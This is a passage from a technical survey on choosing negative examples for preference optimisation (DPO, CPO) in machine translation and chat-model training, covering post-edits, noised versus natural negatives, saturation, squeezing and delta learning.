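A limited literature search found no direct replication of the CPO experiment. Most of the translation work from 2025 and 2026 uses natural negatives without testing noised ones, so it can show that natural negatives work but not that they work better than noised ones.

A common choice is the post-edit, a translation that a person or another model has corrected. The corrected version becomes the preferred output and the original draft becomes the negative. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale version at the AI company Cohere. The model being trained writes a draft, and a second model marks the errors. If there are none, the developers drop the example. Otherwise a third model corrects the draft, and the two models repeat the marking and correcting until no major error remains or ten rounds have passed.

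The negative in such a pair is on-policy and contains a mistake the model actually makes. North Small Translate's score on WMT25 texts, as graded by a language model, rose from 76.2% to 80.1% during the DPO stage. Kocmi and colleagues credit the post-edited pairs with the largest improvements at this stage, but they report no run with another kind of negative. A corrected draft can share much of its text with the original, as a noised copy does, so the result still indicates that heavy overlap alone does not prevent a pair from being useful.

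Editing usually produces the negative, but in their glossary data it produces the preferred output. A language model replaces some terms in a human reference with equally valid alternatives, and the prompt contains a glossary that requires the new terms. The unedited reference becomes the negative. It is a good translation, but it doesn't follow the glossary. Because the two texts differ only in those terms, the pair teaches the model to follow the glossary and gives no signal about general quality.

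Post-edits do not help under every loss. *Tower+* (2025) describes training a multilingual model for translation and general tasks on professional linguists' corrections of an earlier model's output, along with other preference pairs. It reports "little to no improvement" in translation from DPO over SFT, but better results from weighted preference optimisation, which gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce. *StalePO* (2026) also concerns training on old post-edits.

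*Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) tests very small differences in terminology, using 123,518 English–German examples from a business setting. In each example, a human editor had replaced a term in the machine translation with another, although the company's dictionary allowed both. That dictionary has 27 German entries for the English word "transfer". The negatives are natural but off-policy, because several translation systems had produced them over a number of years.

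After SFT on the corrected texts, the model chose the editor's term 53.7% of the time. Berger and colleagues then compared different losses on the same pairs:

| Further training | Uses negatives | Correct terms | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 53.7% | 83.14 |
| SFT on full text and terms | no | 55.8% | 83.01 |
| SFT, contrast over full text | yes | 54.6% | 82.65 |
| SFT, contrast over terms only | yes | 55.6% | 83.15 |
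| SFT and contrast, each over full text and terms | yes | 56.3% | 83.03 |

Only the last two rows show a statistically significant gain in term accuracy. But SFT with extra weight on the terms came within half a point of the best result without using any negatives, so in this task the negatives seem to have added little beyond what the model learned from the corrections. Contrasting the full texts also lowered COMET significantly when the SFT loss had its ordinary weight. The other two contrastive runs in the table gave the SFT loss ten times that weight, so it is unclear whether restricting the contrast to the terms or strengthening SFT prevented the drop.

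### Negatives aimed at particular faults

Other studies choose negatives by the type of mistake rather than by overall quality. In *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce omissions and hallucinations in ALMA-13B. For each source sentence, they collected a human translation, one from ChatGPT and one from DeepL (Google Translate for Icelandic). They used a word aligner, a program that matches words across languages, to measure how much of the source each translation covered. The translation with the highest coverage became the preferred output, and the one with the lowest became the negative. They removed pairs with nearly equal coverage or nearly identical meaning, leaving about 20,000 for DPO training.

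Wu and colleagues tested the result on the 100 sentences in each direction on which ALMA had the lowest COMET scores. GPT-4's estimate of coverage rose from 88.29 to 93.25 out of 100. For the Chinese–English sentences in this set, three volunteers judged 80% of the new translations free of omissions, compared with 56% before, and the share free of hallucinations rose from 64% to about 76%. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they come from sentences chosen for ALMA's poor performance, and another competent model would probably do better on them even without special training. Over the whole test set, BLEU rose slightly and COMET fell.

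In an ablation, they fine-tuned on the preferred translations alone. This did about as well as DPO on the hard sentences but clearly worse on the rest, which is evidence for using negatives, at least with this data. It does not show that low-coverage negatives are better than other kinds, because they did not run DPO with negatives chosen another way.

Artificial negatives can also target a known fault. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) wanted a reliable translator from English into Slovene. Their starting model sometimes answered in the wrong language, stopped early, or began with an unwanted label such as "Slovene translation:". For the first two faults, they used real failures as negatives. For the third, they added the label to a good translation, so the artificial negative reproduced a real mistake but was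 otherwise good. These edited pairs made up about 20% of the data. Most of the rest were pairs of ordinary translations with different COMETKiwi scores.

After DPO, wrong-language output on Wikipedia articles fell from 9.5% to 0.6%, and truncated output fell from 3.5% to 0.2%. Vajda and colleagues give no such figures for the unwanted labels, so it is unclear how well the artificial negatives worked. They also did not train separate models on the natural and artificial pairs.

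Pu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SignDPO*, use a language model to imitate real errors in sign-language translation. They collect imperfect outputs from their own translator and score them for adequacy, faithfulness and fluency. They then fine-tune a small GPT-4.1 model on these outputs, the references and the scores, so that it can write flawed translations on demand. The model's translations are artificial, because it makes them from correct ones, but they are meant to resemble the translator's own mistakes. The method is therefore a possible middle course between adding random noise and waiting for natural errors.

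### Presenting dissimilar pairs first

Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026), in *CLewR*, kept the pairs the same and changed only their order in training. They measured the similarity of the two outputs in each pair by averaging three translation metrics, BLEU, COMET and METEOR. Training started with the least similar pairs, which they regard as easy, and moved on to the most similar. Each pass through the data restarted with the easy pairs to keep the model from forgetting the early examples.

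The pairs came from the data for X-ALMA, a later multilingual translation model, and covered six Romance languages. With CPO on Gemma2-9B, ordering the pairs raised BLEU from 33.53 to 36.24 for translation out of English and from 36.44 to 40.33 for translation into English. COMET rose by 0.42 and 0.73 respectively. Ordering also improved BLEU with ARPO, a variant of CPO that penalises negatives less when they resemble the preferred output, but had no clear benefit with DPOP, a variant of DPO. Dragomir and colleagues tested 20 configurations in total, and ordering significantly improved 13 and made three worse.

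The similarity of a pair evidently affects how a model learns from it, and dissimilar pairs may be more useful early in training than late. But the ordered and unordered runs used the same negatives, so the gains do not show whether training only on similar pairs, or only on dissimilar ones, would produce a better translator.

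## Why might a scrambled sentence teach less than a real mistake?

At least four mechanisms could make a scrambled sentence a poor negative. The loss may give the pair almost no weight (saturation). The sentence may be so unlike anything the model would write that training against it doesn't affect the model's choice between good and nearly good translations. The model may separate the two outputs by fluency alone, without using the source. Finally, lowering the probability of text that is already improbable may shift probability to the wrong outputs (squeezing).

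Saturation and the coverage argument follow from the mathematics of the loss functions. Researchers have proved that squeezing occurs in a simple classifier and have measured it in language models, though not with noised negatives. The fluency shortcut is a conjecture in translation, but researchers have measured a similar effect in models that process images.

### Saturation

Suppose a translation model gives the preferred output a log-probability of −30, a natural negative −34 and a noised negative −90. The numbers are invented. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights on the two pairs in CPO's contrastive term are

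$$\sigma\big(0.1\times(-34+30)\big)=\sigma(-0.4)\approx 0.40,\qquad \sigma\big(0.1\times(-90+30)\big)=\sigma(-6)\approx 0.0025$$

The downward push has a strength of $\beta$ times the weight, which is 0.04 for the natural negative and 0.00025 for the noised one. The SFT term pushes the preferred output up with a strength of 1 in both cases. Training on the noised pair is therefore almost the same as SFT, which would explain why the noised model scored so close to the SFT model.

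Improbable tokens produce larger gradients than probable ones, but in a sentence of ordinary length the difference could not make up for a weight 160 times smaller. A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, and that factor cannot exceed 1.

Even in natural pairs, most of the upward push on the preferred output comes from the SFT term. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that with $\beta = 0.1$ and an SFT weight of 1, the SFT term pushes the preferred output up at least ten times as hard as the contrastive term. The ratio grows as the pair separates, because the contrastive weight shrinks while the SFT weight stays fixed. The paper analyses DPO with an added SFT term, but the same bound applies to CPO. The contrastive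 term therefore mainly adds a downward push on the negative, which saturation removes.

Whether this happened in the CPO experiment depends on how improbable the noised sentences were, but Xu and colleagues report only the final scores. With a log-probability gap of 10 instead of 60, the weight would be 0.27, and with a gap of 20 it would be 0.12, so a lightly damaged sentence could still have a useful weight.

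The best available measurement comes from chat. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked the log-probabilities of preferred answers during SFT, both in their original form and with all their words in random order. The shuffled answers averaged between about −440 and −360, while the unshuffled answers rose from about −130 to −90. When the log-probabilities differ by more than 200, the CPO weight is practically zero. But a complete shuffle is much harsher than deleting a few words and swapping neighbouring ones.

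Under DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5 and saturates only when training has widened its gap well beyond the reference model's. Mouiche and Bahi (2026) found in *Gradient-Gated DPO* that DPO on ordinary chat preferences widened the average gap by 14.45 in Pythia-410M, a small language model. A pair whose gap widened by that much would have a weight of 0.19 at $\beta = 0.1$. The gap may widen faster for noised pairs, whose rejected responses share an obvious fault, but this is a guess.

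### Which outputs the negatives cover

A negative could have plenty of weight and still give the wrong information. Pan and colleagues derive the distribution that minimises the DPO loss, assuming the model can represent any distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the distribution of preferred outputs in the data and $\pi_l$ is the distribution of negatives. An output gains if it is more common among the preferred outputs than among the negatives. Unlike the original derivation of DPO, this result holds even if the data do not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

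In an invented example, a source sentence has only three possible translations, and $\beta$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The reference model slightly favours a translation that omits a detail. The complete and incomplete translations are equally common among the preferred outputs, so any change in their ranking must come from the negatives.

| Translation | Reference model | Preferred outputs | Noised negatives | Optimum with noise | Natural negatives | Optimum with natural negatives |
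|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45% | 49.5% | 1% | 47.4% | 10% | 87.6% |
| Missing a detail | 50% | 49.5% | 1% | 52.6% | 80% | 12.2% |
| Scrambled | 5% | 1% | 98% | under 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% |

With noised negatives, the probability of the scrambled sentence falls almost to zero, but the incomplete translation remains more likely than the complete one by the original ratio of 10 to 9. The two fluent translations are equally rare among the negatives, so dividing by $\pi_l$ doesn't change their order. Most of the natural negatives are the incomplete translation, so they reverse the order. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent would be 10 and the change would be far larger.

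Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that the quality of negatives is often unimportant. Two sets of negatives that differ only where preferred outputs are rare give similar ratios, and so similar models. This is a good reason to expect two kinds of gibberish to perform alike. The argument applies less well to replacing natural negatives with noised ones, because natural negatives fall among plausible translations, where preferred outputs are common.

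The formula assumes that, for a given prompt, the preferred output and the negative are sampled independently. A noised copy breaks this assumption because it is made from the preferred output it is paired with. Picking the best and worst of the same three translations breaks it too, though less severely. The formula also describes the end point of DPO, whereas the CPO experiment used a different loss and only about 170 updates.

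But the conclusion about noise probably holds even without independence. If every preferred sentence is paired only with its own scrambled copy, the contrastive loss never compares the complete translation with the incomplete but fluent one. Nothing in that loss then favours the complete translation, unless the network generalises from the scrambled pairs in some helpful way.

Plausible negatives can also teach little. Pan and colleagues also consider negatives sampled afresh from the model throughout training, with the preferred outputs held fixed. They prove that, for small $\beta$, the DPO gradient is then approximately an SFT gradient plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because the model's own samples are pushed down in proportion to how often they occur, and these pushes cancel on average. The natural negatives in the CPO experiment were the lowest-scoring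 of three translations rather than random samples, so they carried information about which plausible outputs were worse.

### The fluency shortcut

In the railway example, a reader who knows no German can tell that "Just for today, train the Prague to from platform 7" is wrong. A model can likewise rank it below the preferred output using only what it knows about English, so the pair gives it no reason to connect *ausnahmsweise* with "just for today". "Today the Prague train departs from platform 7" is fluent English, and only the German sentence shows what is missing.

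If random deletion removes only "Just for", the result is fluent, and the model can detect the error only by comparing the sentence with the source. But the noise in the CPO experiment was too heavy for this to happen often, and one ungrammatical spot is enough to identify the noised sentence without the source. A strong translation model such as ALMA already writes fluent sentences, so learning to avoid ungrammatical ones would help it little.

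Nobody appears to have tested this shortcut directly in translation, for example by training on noised pairs with the source removed. *mDPO* (2024) reports such a test for images. It compares DPO on 10,000 preference pairs for Bunny-v1.0-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures, with DPO on the same pairs without the pictures. Training without the pictures worked about as well, or slightly better, on a hallucination benchmark. The model had evidently learned which answers people tend to prefer without learning to check them against the picture.

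That result came from ordinary preference data, without scrambled text, so natural negatives do not guarantee that a model will use its input. It also concerns pictures, which a language model may ignore more easily than a sentence it has been trained to translate. Research on the problem continues, and *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) proposes a modified form of preference optimisation to reduce mentions of objects that are not in the image.

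### Squeezing

When training pushes one token's probability down, the gradient largely determines which tokens gain that probability. It lowers the penalised token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so likely tokens get a large boost and unlikely ones almost none.

The table shows one deliberately large step of this kind for a model choosing among four tokens. In the third column the step pushes down the least likely token, and in the last column it pushes down the most likely one.

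| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 79.1% | 58.1% |
| B | 25% | 18.0% | 36.0% |
| C | 4.9% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Pushing down D frees less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability, yet A gains nine points, nearly all from B and C. If B is the better word, this step makes it less likely, even though the target was D. Pushing down A instead makes B more likely. A fluent mistake that the model often makes resembles A, while the broken parts of a noised sentence resemble D.

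Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. For a single choice among fixed options, they prove that the probability of the pushed-down option falls and that of the most likely remaining option rises. They also describe trends that are not guaranteed to hold. Options that were already likely tend to gain probability while unlikely ones lose it, and the effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked or the negative is less likely. *SPS* (2026) describes the same behaviour in reinforcement learning, where pushing down a token of negligible probability barely changes that token's probability but raises the probabilities of the dominant tokens.

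A preference pair is more complicated because training also pushes the preferred output up. At the first token where the two outputs differ, the preceding text is the same, so the two pushes cancel on every logit except those of the two differing tokens. After that point the contexts differ, and each remaining token of the negative is pushed down without a matching upward push. A noised copy often departs from the preferred output early, so much of the sentence could be exposed to squeezing.

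Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect by training Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 natural pairs. Every few updates they measured the log-probabilities of the preferred answers, the negatives and rewordings of each, all of which fell. The log-probability of the tokens the model ranked first rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, faster than that of the preferred answers had risen during SFT. The most likely wording is not necessarily a good one, so squeezing can reinforce a model's existing tendencies, including its mistakes. For example, a translation model that tends to leave out small details might assign even higher probability to its incomplete translations.

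To fix this, they ran SFT on both outputs before DPO, so that the negatives would no longer be improbable. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the baseline's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 preferred them 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had slightly favoured the baseline. This is indirect evidence that very improbable negatives do harm, but the extra SFT also taught the model a wider range of reasonable answers.

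#### Later tests

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) analysed the same kind of simple classifier in more detail. In a toy problem with three classes, they first trained the classifier towards one class and then pushed down a second. The untouched third class also lost probability, and only the first gained. They then applied a correction that their theory predicted would limit squeezing. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the probability of preferred outputs and stopped the probability of the most confident outputs from growing.

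The effect can be much stronger in one model than in another of similar size. When Mouiche and Bahi ran DPO on Anthropic-HH, one of the chat data sets that Ren and Sutherland had used, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 in Pythia-410M and 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On a second data set, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. ALMA descends from LLaMA-2, so the effect may not be strong in ALMA, though the first LLaMA is only a rough guide.

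Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not stop preferred answers from falling in Pythia-410M (by 12.20 with it and 11.90 without it), but it reduced the fall in unrelated answers from 27.55 to 20.27. Mouiche and Bahi had more success with a gate that weakens the push on a negative once its average token probability is very low. With the gate, preferred answers gained 1.17 and unrelated ones lost only 1.42. The gated versions also had win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% when scored by judge models, but on only 30 prompts. Almost any badly scrambled sentence would have a low enough probability to trigger such a gate.

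The closest test of whether easy negatives do harm comes from image captioning. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also weakens the push on improbable negatives, using a 72-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, which compares captions with human ones. Letting extremely easy negatives back in lowered the score to 137.4, below the 140.7 from skipping preference training altogether. But on two broader benchmarks, training with the easy negatives was slightly better than skipping it. The easy negatives were not scrambled text, so the result shows that training with improbable negatives can be worse than no preference training, but it does not show this for noised negatives.

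Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, doubt that one-step squeezing explains a whole DPO run, because the upward and downward pushes interact as the model changes. They took answers from the fully trained model and calculated whether each push, at earlier stages of training, was moving the model towards those answers. On prompts like those in training, most of the movement came from the upward push, and the downward push had no clear effect. On related but different prompts, the downward push at first moved the model away from its eventual answers and only later towards them. Their negatives were natural, but the finding is a reason not to predict the outcome of a run from the mathematics of its first step.

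#### Squeezing and saturation pull in opposite directions

Squeezing requires a strong push on an improbable output, and saturation weakens that push, so the two effects cannot both be large for the same pair at the same moment. In the invented CPO example, the push on the noised negative is only 0.00025 and the SFT term keeps raising the preferred output, so saturation is the more likely explanation. Under DPO, the push starts at 0.05 for every pair, so a scrambled negative could cause squeezing before the push weakens.

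Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's weighting often falls too slowly to prevent this. They are most concerned about moderately easy negatives, for which the weight is still between 0.01 and 0.2. Whether noised negatives do harm may therefore depend on the choice of loss.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The easiest measurement is to run the starting model, without any training, over both sets of pairs to get their log-probabilities, and from those their weights under CPO. If the noised pairs had weights of 0.2 or more, saturation could hardly be the main cause at the start of training. The explanations also predict different results in fairly simple experiments.

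| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Give noised pairs the same weights as natural ones | Noised negatives become much more useful |
| Coverage | With equal weights, test whether the model ranks complete translations above nearly complete ones | Noise improves this ranking no more than SFT does |
| Fluency shortcut | Train on noised pairs with and without the source sentence | The contrastive term has much the same effect in both runs |
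| Squeezing | Track the model's most likely translation and several other good ones | The most likely translation gains while the others lose |

An easy version of the first test would be to repeat the CPO experiment using DPO plus an SFT term. Xu and colleagues have already trained that combination on natural negatives, and it gives both kinds of pair the same starting weight. The result could be hard to interpret, because a strong push on noised negatives could cause squeezing. Wang and colleagues' method could help distinguish squeezing from saturation, since it measures the effects of the upward and downward pushes separately. The downward effect would be close to zero under saturation, but under squeezing it would be large and directed towards the translation the model already favoured.

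The coverage and fluency-shortcut explanations are harder to tell apart, because a scrambled sentence is both implausible and easy to spot. Using a fluent translation of a different source sentence as the negative would separate them. The model would almost never produce that translation for the source in question, so if coverage is the problem, it should do little to improve the choice between good and nearly good translations. But the model could reject it only by using the source, so if the shortcut is the problem, it should work better than a scrambled sentence.

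## In general-purpose training, how bad should the negative be?

Researchers who train chat models have varied the quality of real negatives in much finer steps than translation researchers have. In their experiments, a rather poor negative usually works at least as well as a good one, and the model learns very little from a negative almost as good as the preferred output. The researchers disagree about how good the preferred output has to be.

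### Four grades of negative

Pan and colleagues started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that the Allen Institute for AI had put through SFT for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of chat models. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, then used a reward model's scores to grade the answers as best, high, medium, low or worst. Some DPO runs kept the best answer as the preferred output and varied the grade of the negative. Others kept the worst answer as the negative and varied the grade of the preferred output.

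The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, averaged over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7.

| Preferred output | Negative | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

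On UltraFeedback, changing the negative moved the win rate by only 2.9 points, and the worst negatives gave the best result. Changing the preferred output moved it by 10.7 points. The negatives had the smaller effect even though their average reward-model score varied more, falling 5.3 points from the high grade to the worst, while the average for preferred outputs rose 4.0 points from the low grade to the best.

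The asymmetry is much weaker on the other four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, exact instruction-following and resistance to common falsehoods. With UltraFeedback data, going from high to worst negatives raised the average of these four scores by 2.2 points, and going from low to best preferred outputs raised it by 2.9. With Open Assistant 2, the gains were 0.3 and 2.4. The preferred output therefore matters more than the negative most clearly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares whole answers. This may be partly because the reward model that graded the training data did a similar job.

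A better preferred output also widens the quality gap. The data sets described earlier, which Pan and colleagues built from UltraFeedback, help separate the effect of the wider gap from that of the better output. In one test, they kept the preferred outputs and used worse negatives to widen the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 points, which raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0. In another, they widened the gap from 1.34 to 4.51, and the win rate rose from 28.4 to 29.2. These gains of 1.4 and 0.8 points are much smaller than the gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points that came from better preferred outputs at a roughly constant gap.

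Holding the gap constant meant improving the negatives too, so those larger gains didn't come from the preferred outputs alone. But the data sets that scored 31.6 and 28.4 share the same negatives, and their win rates differ by 3.2 even though their preferred outputs differ by only 0.58 points on the reward scale. On this benchmark, a slight improvement in the preferred output affected the win rate more than a large deterioration in the negative.

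### What imitation had already achieved

Pan and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that DPO with fresh on-policy negatives behaves like SFT on the preferred outputs. They trained one model by SFT on the best answers and another by DPO, using the same answers as preferred outputs and sampling negatives from the model as it trained. The win rates for SFT and DPO were 35.8 and 37.6 on UltraFeedback, and 18.7 and 19.0 on Open Assistant 2. On the other benchmarks, the two methods differed by at most 0.9 points.

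The SFT result helps explain why the grade of the negative mattered so little. Imitating the best UltraFeedback answers raised the win rate from 12.7 to 35.8, higher than three of the four DPO runs that paired those answers with graded negatives, so negatives had little left to add. They had more to add on the other four benchmarks, where SFT averaged 68.1 and DPO with the worst negatives averaged 71.2.

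Changing the source of the answers had a larger effect than changing their grade. When Pan and colleagues replaced a tenth of the pairs of best and low answers with pairs that included an answer from the model itself, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4. In their published procedure, the model's answer becomes the negative if it scores below the existing preferred output, and the new preferred output if it scores above. Some of the gain may therefore come from better preferred outputs.

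### The worst of 200 answers

An answer as bad as the worst of five is not especially rare. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached much further down the range of quality by sampling 200 answers per prompt from the model they were about to train. For both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they used a base model that they had fine-tuned themselves and the developer's instruction-tuned model.

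For each prompt, they scored the answers with a reward model and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then picked seven answers: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each model with DPO, 84 in all.

The following table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for the runs that used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred output. "SD" stands for standard deviation.

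| Negative | Llama, own SFT | Llama-Instruct | Mistral, own SFT | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.50 | 23.75 | 6.90 | 17.63 |
| 2 SD above the mean | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |
| 1 SD above | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| 1 SD below | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
| 2 SD below | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
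| Lowest score | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |

High-scoring answers were almost useless as negatives. In all four models, the most effective negative scored two standard deviations below the mean, although an average answer did nearly as well in the Llama models. Using the lowest-scoring answer gave results 0.7 to 5.0 points worse than using the most effective one.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, as Xiao and colleagues assume, about 2.3% of answers, or four or five out of 200, fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. The best negative was therefore roughly the fifth-worst of 200, which is still very poor compared with the model's other answers. These results are a reason to avoid the very worst answers as negatives, but they give little support to the idea that a negative should be good.

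Using the lowest-scoring answer as the negative worked less well with large samples. With the usual pairing of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, Llama-Instruct scored 45.23 with five samples, 46.88 with 20, 42.98 with 60 and 42.01 with 400. With 400 samples, using a negative that scored two standard deviations below the mean raised the result to 49.09.

#### Why the extreme might fail

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. For a large number of samples $n$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is approximately

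$$2s\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores. The gap keeps growing with $n$, and the extremes become less and less like ordinary answers. In their account, the loss saturates on such pairs and the model fits peculiarities of the outliers instead of learning differences that matter elsewhere. The training curves are consistent with this. Pairs of highest and lowest answers reached the lowest loss of the six data sets they tracked, but did not produce the best model.

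The mathematical part of this explanation has a gap. The formula describes the reward model's scores, which do not appear in the DPO loss. A pair with a very large difference in reward saturates early only if the model being trained can also easily separate the two answers.

The choice of $\beta$ also casts doubt on saturation as the explanation. Three of the four models used 0.01, at which the gap in log-probability must widen by about 300 before a pair's weight drops to 0.05. Mistral-Instruct used 0.1, so its pairs should have saturated sooner, yet it lost least from the lowest-scoring negatives. The models differed in other ways, so this does not rule saturation out. Perhaps the lowest-scoring answers often have an obvious fault, such as breaking off or repeating themselves, that the model can detect without assessing the content. Xiao and colleagues do not analyse what was wrong with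 these answers.

Their practical remedy is to use the worst of five random answers as the negative and the best of a larger sample as the preferred output. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Performance rose in all four models as the larger sample grew from five to 200, apart from a slight drop at the end in Llama-Instruct.

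The remedy also resolves an apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues, who got their best results from the worst negatives. They had five answers per prompt, so their worst answer was probably far less extreme than the worst of 200. The comparison is inexact because they used a different reward model and drew their answers from several sources. Their "high" negatives still averaged 2.3 reward points below the best answers, so they may never have tested the nearly equal pairs that did so badly here.

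### Weak answers paired with weaker ones

All the pairs so far came from collections with at least some strong answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether strong answers are necessary. They hypothesised that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two outputs even when both are worse than what it already writes.

A small experiment on formatting illustrates the idea. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4, consistent with imitation. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, and made almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it at 6.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred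 and rejected answers, far past the examples themselves. This helps when that direction leads to better answers, but it would also exaggerate an accidental difference between the two sides.

#### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The main experiment started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model that Pan and colleagues used. For its own preference data, the Tülu 3 team had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models, some with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate them for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every preferred answer from one small model and every negative from an even smaller one in the same family. They treated the larger model's answer as better without using a judge.

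The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following and chat.

| DPO data | Score of the model that wrote the preferred outputs | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

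The 3B-over-1.5B pairs matched the Tülu 3 data, although GPT-4o rated their preferred outputs lower, at an average of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44 for Tülu 3's. Generating the pairs took about 6% as much computation. The result also held for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with these pairs and to 54.8 with its developers' own preference data.

Geng and colleagues studied the gap using seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained on all 21 pairings. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale. Performance after DPO rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off, and making the negatives even worse did no clear harm.

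Two pairings left the model worse than before training: 72B answers preferred over 32B answers, and 72B over 14B. Geng and colleagues suspect that the negatives were so much better than the model's own answers that lowering their probability suppressed good behaviour. The probability of the preferred outputs also fell, a problem covered in a later section. The model improved less on the 1.5B-over-0.5B pairs than the gap between the two answers would predict, probably because the preferred outputs came from a model much weaker than the one in training.

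#### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that puts each input into one of two classes. A vector of parameters $\theta^*$ classifies everything correctly. Two imperfect teachers, with parameters $\theta_w$ and $\theta_l$, label the inputs, and a student learns to prefer the first teacher's labels. On average, each training step moves the student in the direction

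$$v=\frac{\theta_w}{\lVert\theta_w\rVert}-\frac{\theta_l}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

How far this direction points towards the correct answer is

$$\langle v,\theta^*\rangle=\cos(\theta_w,\theta^*)-\cos(\theta_l,\theta^*)$$

when $\theta^*$ has length one. In this setting a teacher's accuracy depends only on its cosine with $\theta^*$, so the result is positive whenever the preferred teacher is the more accurate of the two. It doesn't matter how bad both are. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction.

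The errors the two teachers don't share remain in $v$ and do harm if they align with the student's own errors. Random errors seldom align in a high-dimensional space. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training must also stop before the leftover errors accumulate.

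The proof does not predict the levelling-off at 0.55, since in the theory a bigger gap helps more. It also assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, but the outputs of two real language models can differ in the same ways, such as in length and layout, across thousands of pairs.

### Does the preferred output have to be good?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred outputs largely determines how good the model can become, and they think it unreasonable to expect a model's answers to be much better than the preferred ones it trained on. Geng and colleagues, however, found that a model could outperform the one that wrote its preferred outputs. On the mathematics test GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.7, while the Tülu 3 model improved from 76.0 to 81.5 after DPO with Llama's answers as the preferred outputs.

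They also compared the best result for each model that supplied preferred outputs. Better outputs improved DPO until they came from a model about as good as the one being trained, after which further gains in quality made little difference. SFT kept improving as the outputs got better, but even with outputs from a 72B model it gained less than DPO did with outputs from a 3B model.

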